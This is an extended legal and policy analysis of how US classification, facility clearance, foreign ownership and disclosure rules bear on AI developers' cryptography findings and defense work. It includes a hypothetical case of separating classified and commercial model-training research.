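In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the news agency AFP took the statement as an apparent sign that the companies were still running encryption tests. AFP based this on a sentence the companies had credited to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, about the futility of slowing research. The statement does say, in the present tense, that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. But such tests could continue during a pause in research, because a company can measure a model's abilities without asking it to develop a particular weakness into a working attack.

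### Goldwasser's argument and the government's reasons

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. Goldwasser accepts that a discovery threatening systems in use should stay private while people assess it and prepare a fix, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

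The history of DES partly supports her argument. Biham and Shamir found the attack in another country, without help from IBM. Meanwhile, designers who did not know about it kept building weak ciphers. One was FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT. Biham and Shamir say FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. But the secret lasted 16 years, which is valuable to an intelligence agency, and the NSA would probably regard the arrangement with IBM as a success.

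A similar secret would probably not last as long now. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. Once several companies have models that can do this work, how soon someone else makes the same discovery depends on how quickly other developers catch up, which has usually taken months rather than decades.

The government has given its reasons for replacing vulnerable cryptography, but not for the reported pause. In its December 2 release, the NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and that some equipment will be hard to update because its cryptography is built into the hardware. These are good reasons to move quickly to the new standards. They could also justify keeping an attack secret until the move is further along, but they do not explain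 why the companies should stop looking for other attacks.

The best public explanation for the pause is VandeHei's report that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer this fear, because a rival that would need a year to find an attack could get it much sooner by stealing a company's files. Not doing the research would prevent such a theft, but the risk is also a reason to protect the work better, which the companies say they are doing.

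A pause could also keep failed attacks from being published, and a failed attack on a cipher is useful evidence that the cipher is sound. More than 20 cryptographers formed a group in late November to review papers Anthropic was about to publish on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Their statement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they put in. An agency has much less reason to keep a failed attack secret than a successful one, but a small team working under its supervision might publish neither.

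### Whether the 2026 findings are classified

No news report through December 7 described a decision to classify any of the findings, so what follows is inference from the rules and the companies' disclosures.

If the companies found the weaknesses with their own money, for their own purposes and without classified information, the findings fall outside the classification rules. The joint statement is consistent with this, since the researchers were testing the companies' own unreleased models, but it does not explicitly confirm it. Because the companies refuse to give dates, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular discovery came before or after the government began advising the researchers.

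Telling the government about a finding does not give the government ownership of it. Anthropic gave officials drafts of its lattice papers, then published the most important ones in full on November 30. Those papers were easier to release because their main attack needs a quantum computer and offers an advantage only for keys much larger than anyone uses. But the case shows that a company can share its cryptographic work with the government and still publish it.

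Suppose an NSA mathematician reads a company's report describing a weakness in a cipher, improves the attack tenfold, and lists the foreign networks that still use the cipher. An official could classify the improvement and the list because the government produced them, but the company's original description would keep its status. If the mathematician then tells the company about the improvement, the company has received classified information and has to keep it separate from its own notes.

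Section 117.13(f) may also have required Anthropic, as a cleared contractor, to submit its findings to the government. Neither company has said that it reported under this rule, and the NSA's release describes the reports as responsible disclosure, the ordinary practice of warning those affected before publishing a flaw. Submitting the findings would not have made them eligible for classification.

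British officials know at least something about the findings. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying the discovery is new and "valid". This is weak evidence about whether the findings are classified, since the two governments routinely share secrets.

#### Powers other than classification

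Classification controls who may see information, but it does not let an official stop a company from doing research. The reported pause must therefore have another basis, most likely the companies' consent. The companies may have felt some pressure to agree. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after scrutiny by the NSA, and a company awaiting a decision on its next model would hesitate to refuse the agency.

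Other laws can restrict private discoveries more directly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can block the publication of a patent application even if the government has no property interest in the invention. The act does not affect a company that keeps its method secret and never applies for a patent. Export controls can restrict sending some technical information abroad or sharing it with foreign employees in the United States, though they generally exempt published research.

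The criminal statute on disclosing secrets about codes, section 798 of title 18, is harder to assess. Its own definition of classified information covers anything an agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for national security reasons, and does not mention ownership. A prosecutor could argue that the NSA only has to designate a private finding about a cipher the government uses for the statute to cover it. A company could answer that Congress meant information classified under the president's orders, and that punishing people for publishing their own mathematics would violate the First Amendment. The company has the better argument, but few executives would want to test it in a criminal trial.

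### How later work could become classified

The small team that the NSA reportedly wants would change the companies' position more than the pause would, because a pause gives a company no new government information, while a team that coordinates closely with the agency could receive some every week.

A contract is the clearest route to classification. If the NSA pays a company to find out whether the weakness extends to longer keys, the agency's classification guide can make the answer Secret or Top Secret. The earlier discovery would not become government property merely because the contract builds on it. The contract should still list what the company already knew, with dates. Without that list, a guide that makes "the weakness and all methods of exploiting it" Top Secret would invite a dispute about the company's original notes.

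A classified briefing can have nearly the same effect without any payment. For example, an NSA official might tell the team that one of its three planned approaches works and that the agency has used it for years. Any write-up of that approach would then at least arguably incorporate what the official said. Dropping the other two approaches could also reveal what the official said to colleagues who know the original plan. Without the briefing, the researchers might well have tried all three and found the answer within a month, but after it they could no longer show that they had found the answer on their own.

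Tuchman's clearance put IBM in much the same position. The NSA could discuss the cipher with him frankly, which probably improved it, but the clearance also made it hard for anyone at IBM to say which ideas were the company's own.

Government material can enter the work in less obvious ways. The agency might lend the team a program for testing ciphers, supply intercepted traffic for testing an attack, or return a draft with comments. Even a comment like "remove section 4" can reveal that the agency considers the method in that section important. If the comment is classified, a revised draft that explains why the section is missing would be classified too. The agency can avoid this by giving unclassified advice, as it presumably did when it consulted the companies on their public statement.

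The proposals Reuters described would make such exchanges more common. The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and get a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

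A clearance does not by itself make anyone's work secret. A cleared researcher who has received nothing classified can study a public cipher and produce an unclassified result. But the clearance removes the main obstacle to briefing that person on classified information.

A government right to review a finding before publication would not make it classified, since the company would have produced it for itself. Such review has a precedent from 1981, when a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. An AI company that also sells to the Pentagon and needs approval for its next model would find such advice harder to ignore than a professor would.

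According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, a joint government statement on December 2 promised more engagement with AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen digital systems. These groups need to know which systems to replace, so the government has a strong reason to keep much of this work unclassified. Even when findings are undisclosed, repairs can hint at them. On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, and readers could reasonably wonder whether the undisclosed findings concern it.

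If a company allowed only the small team briefed by the NSA to do cryptography research, it would lose its best way of keeping later discoveries unclassified. A second team with no government contact could repeat the work from public sources and publish the result as its own. Without that team, people could question whether every new finding relied on what the NSA had told the first one.

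## Company structure, facility clearances and foreign ownership

The security rules treat two research teams in one company as a single contractor. A developer can separate its government work more firmly by putting it in another company. Three of the four developers that signed the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements did this through limited liability companies, while Anthropic signed in its own name.

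### The four signing companies

| Developer | Company that signed | Listed place of performance | Facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Las Vegas | Not given in the award records |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | Reston, Virginia | Not given in the award records |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | San Francisco | Not given in the award records |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | San Francisco | Top Secret, according to the California court order |

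The listed places may only be business addresses. HigherGov lists Las Vegas for OpenAI and, in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*, Reston for Google, but according to all four award notices, most of the work is expected to take place in the Washington area. The HigherGov entry for AIQ Phase does not mention xAI, so a database search for the developer's name could miss the agreement.

#### What a separate company achieves

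The main benefit concerns the prior-access test in section 117.13(f), which depends on what each legal entity has received. For example, OpenAI Public Sector might read a classified study of how foreign hackers use language models, while its parent never sees the study. If the parent's researchers later reach a similar conclusion, the parent can say that it had no prior access. Anthropic would have to make the harder argument that one of its teams had access and another did not.

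Using a separate company also limits the scope of inspections. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, government security reviewers may arrive unannounced and examine the contractor's employees and "all areas and receptacles" under its control. For a subsidiary with one office in Virginia, the review covers that office. If the whole developer is the contractor, the rule extends in principle to every building it controls, although reviewers would have little reason to search departments such as marketing.

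#### What it does not achieve

The subsidiary usually has few resources of its own, because the parent trains the models, owns the weights, employs the researchers and rents the computers. If a model fails on a Secret report, the people most likely to understand the failure work for the parent. A contractor may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, so before those people could see the report, the subsidiary would have to hire them or the parent would need a facility clearance. If the subsidiary hands classified work to its parent as a subcontractor, both companies need clearances, and the subsidiary's must be at least as high as the parent's.

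HigherGov lists no subcontracts under any of the four agreements. This is weak evidence that the subsidiaries do the work alone, because a parent can lend staff and software under an internal agreement that never appears in a public database. The official subcontract records are also unreliable. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a security researcher planted two false subcontracts to OpenAI in those records to expose a flaw, and that both were still there when the article was written.

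Using a separate company also does not change what the government has an interest in. If the parent trains a special model because its subsidiary's contract calls for one, the parent has arguably produced that model for the government, even though it is not a party to the contract. An engineer who works at both companies also takes the same knowledge to each.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

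Suppose a developer sets up a subsidiary to adapt its model for an intelligence agency. To sponsor the subsidiary for a facility clearance, the agency has to show that the subsidiary has a real need for access to classified information in connection with a government requirement. That need can arise as early as the bidding, but a developer cannot get a clearance just to be ready for future work.

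The agency that supervises contractors' security then checks the subsidiary. The subsidiary must be organized under United States law, be located in the country or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. It must also not be under so much foreign influence that a clearance would harm the national interest. The agency can also refuse any company it judges to be an unacceptable risk.

The subsidiary must fill three positions with people who hold clearances at the same level as its own:

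- The senior management official is accountable for the company's classified operations and cannot delegate that accountability.
- The facility security officer supervises the day-to-day security measures.
- The insider threat official runs a program that gathers and reports signs that an employee may misuse access.

The people who hold these positions must be United States citizens, except in exceptional circumstances, and one person may hold more than one position. A company that processes classified information on computer systems at its own premises also needs a manager for the security of those systems.

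The senior management official's job shows the practical difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. This official must stay "fully informed" about classified operations and certify every year that the company has inspected its own security. A subsidiary can give the job to its president, who may have few other duties. When a developer signs for itself rather than through a subsidiary, the job normally falls to the chief executive or someone close to that rank, who also decides what the commercial business does next.

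An insider threat program should be easier for an AI developer to set up than for most companies new to classified work, because AI developers already watch for employees who might steal model weights. A corporate family may run one program for all its companies, but each cleared company must separately appoint the person in charge. The program must also report to the government, which an engineer on the commercial side may not expect when the same staff monitor both commercial and classified work.

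The last major form is Standard Form 328, a certificate of foreign interests. If the supervising agency is satisfied, it issues the facility clearance. It may issue an interim clearance sooner, at its discretion. Vetting Anthropic took 18 months, longer than the original term of the 2025 agreements.

A facility clearance lets a company access classified information but not store it. To store it, the company needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and procedures. A developer could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance but have no room where its staff may open a Secret document, and instead send staff to government buildings to read such documents.

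#### Narrower kinds of access

Some developers need very little classified information, perhaps only the score their model received on the government's secret cyber test. An agency can request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined purpose if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. The company still has to meet the ordinary requirements, so a limited clearance saves less work than it might seem to.

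An agency can also grant access to an individual, outside the industrial security program, instead of clearing the company. For instance, it might hire a developer's cryptographer as its own consultant. The cryptographer could not tell anyone at the developer what the agency said, and would have to be careful about doing similar research there.

#### Keeping the clearance

The company must report changes in its ownership, its key managers and its foreign interests. If the supervising agency invalidates the clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts, and it may continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. If the supervising agency revokes the clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

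Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has a clearance, partly because a contractor is not allowed to use its clearance "for advertising or promotional purposes". It is allowed to advertise jobs that require a clearance, so job listings are sometimes the best public clue, but they are not proof, because a cleared engineer might work under another company's contract. The public knows about Anthropic's clearance because the company and the Pentagon went to court.

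### Excluding the parent from classified information

The supervising agency considers a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. This would bring the parent's own managers and premises into the program and remove much of the reason for having a subsidiary.

The alternative is to exclude the parent formally. The subsidiary's board adopts a resolution, using wording from the Code of Federal Regulations, and gives the government a copy. The board affirms that the parent does not need classified information, will not have it and can be effectively kept from it. It also affirms that the parent is not in a position to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts".

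A subsidiary can carry out the promise to keep classified information from its parent by having separate offices, computers and managers. The promise that the parent won't disrupt classified contracts is much harder to keep when the parent is an AI developer. A holding company that owns a shipyard can leave the yard's managers alone for years, but an AI developer makes the product its subsidiary delivers. It decides when to retire a model, which requests the next model will refuse, and how many engineers to lend the subsidiary. Any of these decisions could disrupt a classified contract, even if nobody at the parent knows the contract's details.

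The board could answer that the promise concerns how the subsidiary protects information and performs its contracts, and that every contractor depends on suppliers. This seems the better reading, since otherwise almost no parent could qualify for exclusion. The subsidiary's case would be stronger if its license guaranteed it a fixed version of the model for the length of the contract. The parent could then change its commercial product without forcing a change on the classified network.

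An excluded parent can still know the subsidiary's revenue, unclassified costs and number of employees, but not why a classified project failed. The parent's directors might therefore have to decide whether to spend another $50 million on a project after hearing only that the customer was unhappy and that the subsidiary's president recommends continuing.

OpenAI plans to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but how this would work depends on whether the parent company has a facility clearance. If it does, its own safety staff can hold personal clearances and investigate an alert. If the government has excluded the parent, the researchers have to work for a cleared company and could not describe a classified alert to the parent's safety executives. The award records do not show which arrangement OpenAI uses.

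Anthropic holds its agreement directly, not through a subsidiary, but it can ask to exclude individuals from access to classified information. The government's list of key managers includes anyone with direct or indirect authority over the company's management. The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might count as key managers because they can elect and remove a majority of the board. They do not run the company's contracts, so excluding them would probably be simple. Excluding the chief executive would be much harder to justify. It is not public whether the government has excluded anyone.

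### Foreign ownership, control or influence

When the government assesses a company, it also considers the company's immediate, intermediate and ultimate parents, so creating a subsidiary does not exclude the parent's foreign investors from review. If a foreign fund gains power over OpenAI, the government will examine what that means for its subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, even if the fund has never dealt with the subsidiary.

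A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of classified contracts. This is true even if the foreign interest has never used that power. For a foreign government, the test expressly includes power it could use in the future or holds indirectly, for example through a contract or the ability to influence board appointments.

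Section 117.11 does not set a percentage of foreign ownership that disqualifies a company. The supervising agency weighs factors including the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States, the sensitivity of the information, the size of the holding and whether a foreign government owns any part of the company. A 1 percent holding by a state that spies on American laboratories may therefore matter more than a 4 percent holding by a friendly country's pension fund.

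Foreign influence can also come from loans, contracts and sales. A foreign state might own no shares in a developer but supply a third of its revenue and host its largest data center. The supervising agency could then require the developer to find other customers, renegotiate the data center contract or physically separate the staff who do classified work.

#### The remedies

The agency can choose from increasingly severe measures to address foreign ownership. The last four in the table also require the company's board to have a permanent government security committee, made up mainly of cleared directors.

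| Remedy | Position of the foreign interest | Main change | Limit on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board names the investor and its shares, bars it from classified information and certifies every year that the resolution is still effective | None |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but no effective control | At least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director | None |
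| Special security agreement | Owns or effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority | Top Secret and some other categories generally need a special government finding |
| Proxy agreement | Owns or effectively controls the company | Cleared Americans exercise the owner's votes | None |
| Voting trust | Owns or effectively controls the company | Cleared Americans also take legal title to the owner's shares | None |

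A special security agreement limits the company's access to classified information because the foreign owner still takes part in running the business. Before the company can see Top Secret information, the government must find that access is consistent with the national interest. For some categories, another agency must also agree: the NSA for communications security information, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data and the Director of National Intelligence for certain intelligence. A proxy agreement or voting trust is a harsher remedy but does not limit access, because the owner is little more than a beneficiary and the government has less to guard against.

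The owner may keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of most of the company's assets. The proxy holders and trustees make the other decisions. They must have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner.

These two remedies would be awkward for a foreign AI developer. Suppose a European developer sells its model to the Pentagon through an American subsidiary under a proxy agreement. The subsidiary must be a viable business independent of its owner. That is realistic for a factory with its own machines and workers, but an AI subsidiary that receives every new model from Europe would have nothing new to sell if the deliveries stopped. It would probably need a permanent license to the weights and enough engineers to maintain them. Even then, the government would have to trust that nobody in Europe had hidden anything in the weights before delivery.

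### Anthropic's foreign investors

Anthropic has at least two foreign state investors. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, joined a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). The fund invested again in two rounds in 2026, according to *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha). Singapore's sovereign fund GIC helped lead the second 2026 round.

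Neither account gives the size of the two funds' holdings, but the latest round roughly limits how much each could have bought in it. Investors put in $65 billion at a post-deal valuation of $965 billion, so together they bought about 6.7 percent of Anthropic. At least eleven investors shared that stake, and ten of them, including GIC, led or co-led the round. Each fund therefore probably bought a small fraction of the 6.7 percent, in addition to anything it already owned.

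Anthropic's voting structure would reduce this influence further. The company's October 2026 filing to go public gives ordinary Class A shares one vote each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so an investor with 5 percent of the other votes would have about 2.5 percent of the total. The trust elects most of the board.

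On these facts, a board resolution would probably be enough for each fund, and the government may not have required even that. State ownership counts against both funds, but neither seems close to controlling the company. If either had a right to a board seat, Anthropic would more likely need a security control agreement. No such right appears in the public accounts, and the government has not published any measures it required. It did give Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, so it must have found the foreign holdings acceptable or required measures that made them so. That finding could change, because a company has to file an updated certificate after any material change in its foreign interests.

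The largest outside investments in Anthropic would raise no foreign ownership question by themselves, because they come from American companies. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Strategic partners also hold much of their stake in Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

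A listed company has less control over who buys its stock. If an investor sends a cleared company a Schedule 13D, the disclosure that large shareholders of public companies file, the company must give the government a copy along with its own report. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share. The investor in the earlier example would then have about 5 percent of the votes instead of 2.5 percent, although the trust would still choose most of the directors.

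### xAI inside SpaceX

AIQ Phase signed its agreement in July 2025, when xAI was still a separate company. In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI and the social network X, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). If AIQ Phase already had a clearance, it would have had to report the change in ownership. The award records don't show whether it had one or what role it has now. In May, the Pentagon made its classified-network agreement with SpaceX.

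SpaceX brought long experience with secret work. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security launch program, which serves the Space Force and the agency that operates spy satellites. The company says in the risk section of its *S-1/A*, its amended filing to go public, that some government contracts require facility clearances and cleared employees. Without them, it could be unable to bid on or perform classified programs and might lose existing contracts.

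That does not automatically give AIQ Phase a clearance, because a clearance belongs to one legal entity. But it simplifies the parent's position, since a parent that already has a clearance need not be excluded. SpaceX could also do classified AI work itself, without involving the smaller company.

The merger probably made any foreign investors in xAI less of a concern. An investor who exchanged xAI shares for SpaceX shares would own a smaller part of a larger company, and Elon Musk controlled both companies. The government would still consider the investor's holding along with every other foreign interest in SpaceX.

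But the merger could be a disadvantage for xAI's commercial research. SpaceX has had access to classified information under many contracts. If SpaceX directly employs the researchers who train Grok, an official could argue that their employer had already had access to classified material on many subjects, including satellites and communications. That would not be enough by itself to classify a discovery, but keeping the researchers in a separate company without a clearance would avoid most of that argument. Washington Technology says xAI was "folded into" SpaceX, which could mean either that SpaceX employs the researchers directly or that they work for a separate company under it.

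### How much a clearance is worth to each company

SpaceX depends on government work far more than Anthropic does. SpaceX attributes about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, roughly $3.7 billion of $18.7 billion, to federal agencies. Anthropic's contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. On its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, that would be less than $46 million. The figure may leave out some military use of Claude, because agencies that use Claude through Palantir have their contracts with Palantir.

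Losing a clearance would therefore threaten a large part of SpaceX's business but very little of Anthropic's direct revenue. Anthropic is more worried about how a dispute with the government would affect its reputation. In its filing, it warns that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A developer in this position can refuse classified work on terms it dislikes. SpaceX would find that much harder, and the government could use its rocket business to put pressure on its AI business.

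### Reaching classified customers through a cleared partner

A developer's model can be used for classified work even if the developer has no facility clearance. A partner company holds the classified contract, runs the model on the classified network and provides the cleared staff, while the developer supplies the weights and software under a commercial license. Claude first reached defense and intelligence agencies this way, with Palantir as the partner.

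The industrial security rules do not apply to the developer as long as its employees have no access to classified information. It does not need cleared executives or have to file a certificate of foreign interests, and its commercial research still involves no prior access to classified information. For a small developer with foreign shareholders, working without access may be the only practical way to contribute to classified work.

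Cloud providers can fill the same role. An agency might rent a model on a cloud system approved for Secret information, and the provider's cleared technicians would install updates. The developer would have to trust the provider with a copy of the weights in a place the developer's staff cannot enter. The license should set out who may copy the weights, who may fine-tune them and what happens to them when the license ends.

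The arrangement is harder to maintain when a fault appears only with Secret data. One of the developer's engineers may need to see the data, in which case the developer needs a clearance like any other subcontractor. Palantir could sponsor the developer, but the process takes a year or more, which is too slow if users need the fault fixed within a week.

The developer also deals with the agency through the partner. If the developer forbids certain uses, it has to write those limits into its agreement with the partner, and the partner has to pass them on to the agency. The partner may learn of a violation that it cannot lawfully describe to the developer. The partner can also replace the model with a competitor's, as happened on Palantir's Maven system, and keep the contract.

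Anthropic's later clearance suggests that it wanted a closer relationship with these customers than it could have through a partner. Poulson reports that OpenAI also contracted directly with U.S. Cyber Command, for $3.5 million of "AI platform training". That is about 75 percent more than the Pentagon initially committed under OpenAI's prototype agreement. The description does not show whether the work involved classified information. Teaching officers to write better prompts might not require access to it, but watching them apply the lessons in a real operation would.

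A developer and a defense contractor could also set up a joint venture. The venture can get its own clearance if it is a legal entity, such as a corporation or partnership, and has a sponsor or a classified contract. The developer could send a few engineers to work there full time while its main business remained uncleared. Those engineers could work with the Secret data themselves, but if a repair required changing the base model, they would face the same difficulty as a subsidiary with an excluded parent.

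## Keeping staff, methods and publications apart inside a lab

A developer that does classified work in its own name, rather than through a subsidiary, has to separate that work from its commercial work inside the company. The separation stops secrets from spreading and gives the company evidence that a commercial discovery did not come from classified material. The security rules deal mostly with protecting secrets, so the company has to arrange much of that evidence itself.

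### The cleared team and its network

Most developers would start with a small cleared team, because anyone who reads a Secret report may later carry something from it into other work, and 12 people are easier to track than 300. But a small team lacks specialists. If the agency's model starts garbling long documents, the person who designed the part of the base model that handles them may have no clearance.

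Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, a company may share classified information with cleared employees only if they need it for work essential to a classified contract. A cleared engineer who wants to know how the model fails on Secret reports in order to improve the public product does not qualify. The company must also have a system to verify that it uses classified information only for a "lawful and authorized" government purpose.

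The rules require access records for Top Secret material. A developer would benefit from keeping them for Secret material too, listing who read which reports and attended which briefings. If an official later asks whether a commercial researcher's idea came from a Secret study, the developer can use these records to show that the researcher never saw the study.

The team also needs its own rooms and computers. The company must have a way to deter and detect people taking classified material out, which can include random inspections of belongings. It has to limit these inspections to the buildings or areas where people do classified work, so giving the team its own entrance means other staff don't have to be inspected.

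Models, code and public data can come onto the team's classified network after a security check, but nothing can leave until a trained reviewer approves it. The network's copies of the lab's tools therefore tend to become outdated, and engineers cannot search the web from it. It is best to do as much of the work as possible outside the network. An engineer can write and debug the training code using public documents, copy it in, and use the classified network only for the final training and tests. The code then has an ordinary file history that the company can show to anyone.

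Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), department employees overseeing a program at a contractor's facility keep control of their work products, including unclassified ones. Because government control can make information eligible for classification, a visiting official should write comments on a government laptop rather than in the lab's shared documents.

### Company-funded research and dated records

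Defense firms call research that they pay for themselves and no contract requires "independent research and development." Traditional contractors can recover some of the cost through the overhead they charge on government contracts, but the Pentagon's data-rights rules still treat the work as privately funded. An AI developer that receives a fixed payment has little reason to claim such costs. If it claims none, it can say simply that the government did not pay for the research.

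Most of an AI lab's research budget goes to computing. If a commercial experiment runs over a weekend on machines the agency is paying for, an official could argue that the agency helped fund the result. The lab should charge classified and commercial jobs to separate accounts and label every training run with its project. Engineers who work on both would have to record their hours, which many AI researchers have never done.

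The company also needs a dated record of what it had before the contract began, covering its code, training methods, test sets and known faults. The record should include unfinished ideas and failed experiments, because disputes are most likely to concern work that was half done at that point. To prove the date without revealing the contents, the company can leave a digital fingerprint of the files with an outside auditor. Anyone given the files can later check that they match the fingerprint.

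Such a record matters more because the Pentagon's aims are hard to predict. Business Law Today argues that the department's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI is conflicted, and notes that the department needs systems it can modify and upgrade. That need may lead it to read its rights broadly.

Classified records are much less useful as proof in a lawsuit over who invented a method. Engineers must date their classified working papers, which could show when an idea arose. But the company may not show those papers to lawyers hired solely to represent it in court unless the agency that controls the information specifically authorizes it.

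A contractor that wants to keep classified material for more than two years after a contract ends must justify doing so, and one acceptable reason is that the material will help its independent research. A weapons manufacturer whose next product will also be secret might sensibly give this reason. For an AI lab, doing so could be a serious mistake, because research that draws on the retained material could meet the prior-access requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations.

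### A hypothetical training method

The following case is hypothetical. It uses the invented classification guide for the contract to adapt a language model for intelligence analysts.

The agency wants the model to compare reports that contradict each other. A cleared engineer notices that the model usually picks the longer report as the true one. This worries the agency, which suspects one of its sources of sending long, detailed fabrications. The engineer writes two versions of each training example, one with the true account in the longer report and one with it in the shorter report, and penalizes the model if its answer changes between the two. On 400 pairs of Secret reports, the error rate falls from 31 percent to 9 percent. The public model probably has the same fault, and the engineer wants to fix it there too.

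| What the engineer wants to take across | Decision | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The general method | May cross after review | A guide that makes methods of adapting the model Secret |
| The evidence that it works | Stays, but the commercial team can produce its own | A new row that makes overall error rates unclassified |
| The reason the agency needed it | Stays | Declassification by the agency |

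#### The method

The engineer developed the method under the contract, so the government has an interest in it and an official could classify it. The company is protected by the row in the guide that makes general training methods unclassified. The engineer writes a half-page note describing the paired examples and the penalty, without mentioning any topic or the format of the reports. The note also leaves out the strength of the penalty, which the engineer chose by trying ten values on Secret reports. That number probably reveals nothing, but the commercial team can easily find its own value.

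Describing the fault is harder. The guide classifies as Secret which kinds of reports the model fails on, and "it believes the longer report" comes close to revealing that. But published research already describes how language models favor longer answers, so the engineer could write that the method makes a model's answers more consistent when documents differ in length, without mentioning that the agency's model had failed. The company should have the agency approve this wording, because the approval will help if anyone questions the method later.

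#### The evidence

The figures of 31 and 9 percent are Secret under the guide. Even without them, the note reveals a result, because if the cleared team tried 20 methods and sends out only one, the commercial team will guess that it worked. The guide does not cover the bare fact that a general method helped, so the agency could allow the note without the figures. If it refused, it might still let the engineer send a list of all 20 methods and leave the commercial team to test them.

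That would cost more, but not prohibitively. If one test runs on 64 processors for five days, it uses 7,680 processor-hours and costs about $23,000 at $3 per processor-hour. Testing all 20 would cost about $461,000.

Engineers who have never seen the reports then repeat the experiment with conflicting newspaper articles, on the commercial budget, and find that mistakes fall from 26 to 11 percent. These figures belong to the company, which can use them to decide whether to put the method in the public model. The cleared engineer cannot tell these engineers how their result compares with the one on Secret reports, even if they have missed an improvement that would be obvious to anyone who had seen both results.

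Software companies used a similar arrangement in the 1980s to make computers compatible with IBM's. One team studied IBM's built-in software and described what it did. Another team, which had not seen IBM's code, wrote a replacement from the description. The aim was to avoid infringing copyright, so the first team did not need IBM's permission to pass the description to the second. Here, the company needs to be sure the description is unclassified before it leaves the network.

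#### The reason

The agency's doubts about its source have to stay on the classified side. Anyone who learned of them could work out that the agency had a source sending it long reports, and a hostile intelligence service might realize that the agency had detected its fabrications. The commercial team does not need to know about the doubts, because the fault is worth fixing for any customer who compares documents.

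#### The result

The company uses the method in its next public model. It trains that model on newspaper articles, so the weights contain nothing from the agency's reports. The company keeps the approved note and the records of the second experiment in case of a dispute.

If the guide had made methods of adapting the model Secret, the engineer could not have passed on anything. The commercial team might still have found the method in published papers, but the engineer could not have joined the project or hinted that it was on the right track. If the guide had not covered methods, the engineer would have had to protect the idea and ask the agency about it, and the fix might have missed the next release. The outcome therefore depends more on a row someone wrote in the guide before the contract began than on anything the engineer does afterward.

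### Publishing unclassified results

A company cannot always publish the unclassified results of defense work. In ordinary Pentagon contracts, the main restriction is the clause *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016). It bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract or any related program outside its own organization, unless the information is already public, the contracting officer has approved its release in writing, or it results from certain fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and must put a similar requirement in its subcontracts. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so approval could come too late for a conference even if the contractor asks on time.

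The clause keeps its number under the Department of War's July 2026 rules. The rules direct contracting officers to use it when a contractor will see or generate unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". That wording could cover almost any contract to build a military AI tool.

In the hypothetical case, the clause would not stop the engineer from giving the unclassified method to commercial colleagues, because they work for the same organization. If the engineer worked for a subsidiary and the colleagues for its parent, the parties could disagree about whether the two companies were one "organization". A paper describing the method would need approval if it pertained to the contract. The company could argue that a paper about the experiment with newspaper articles did not pertain to it, but asking would be safer because the idea came from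 the contract.

#### The exception for fundamental research

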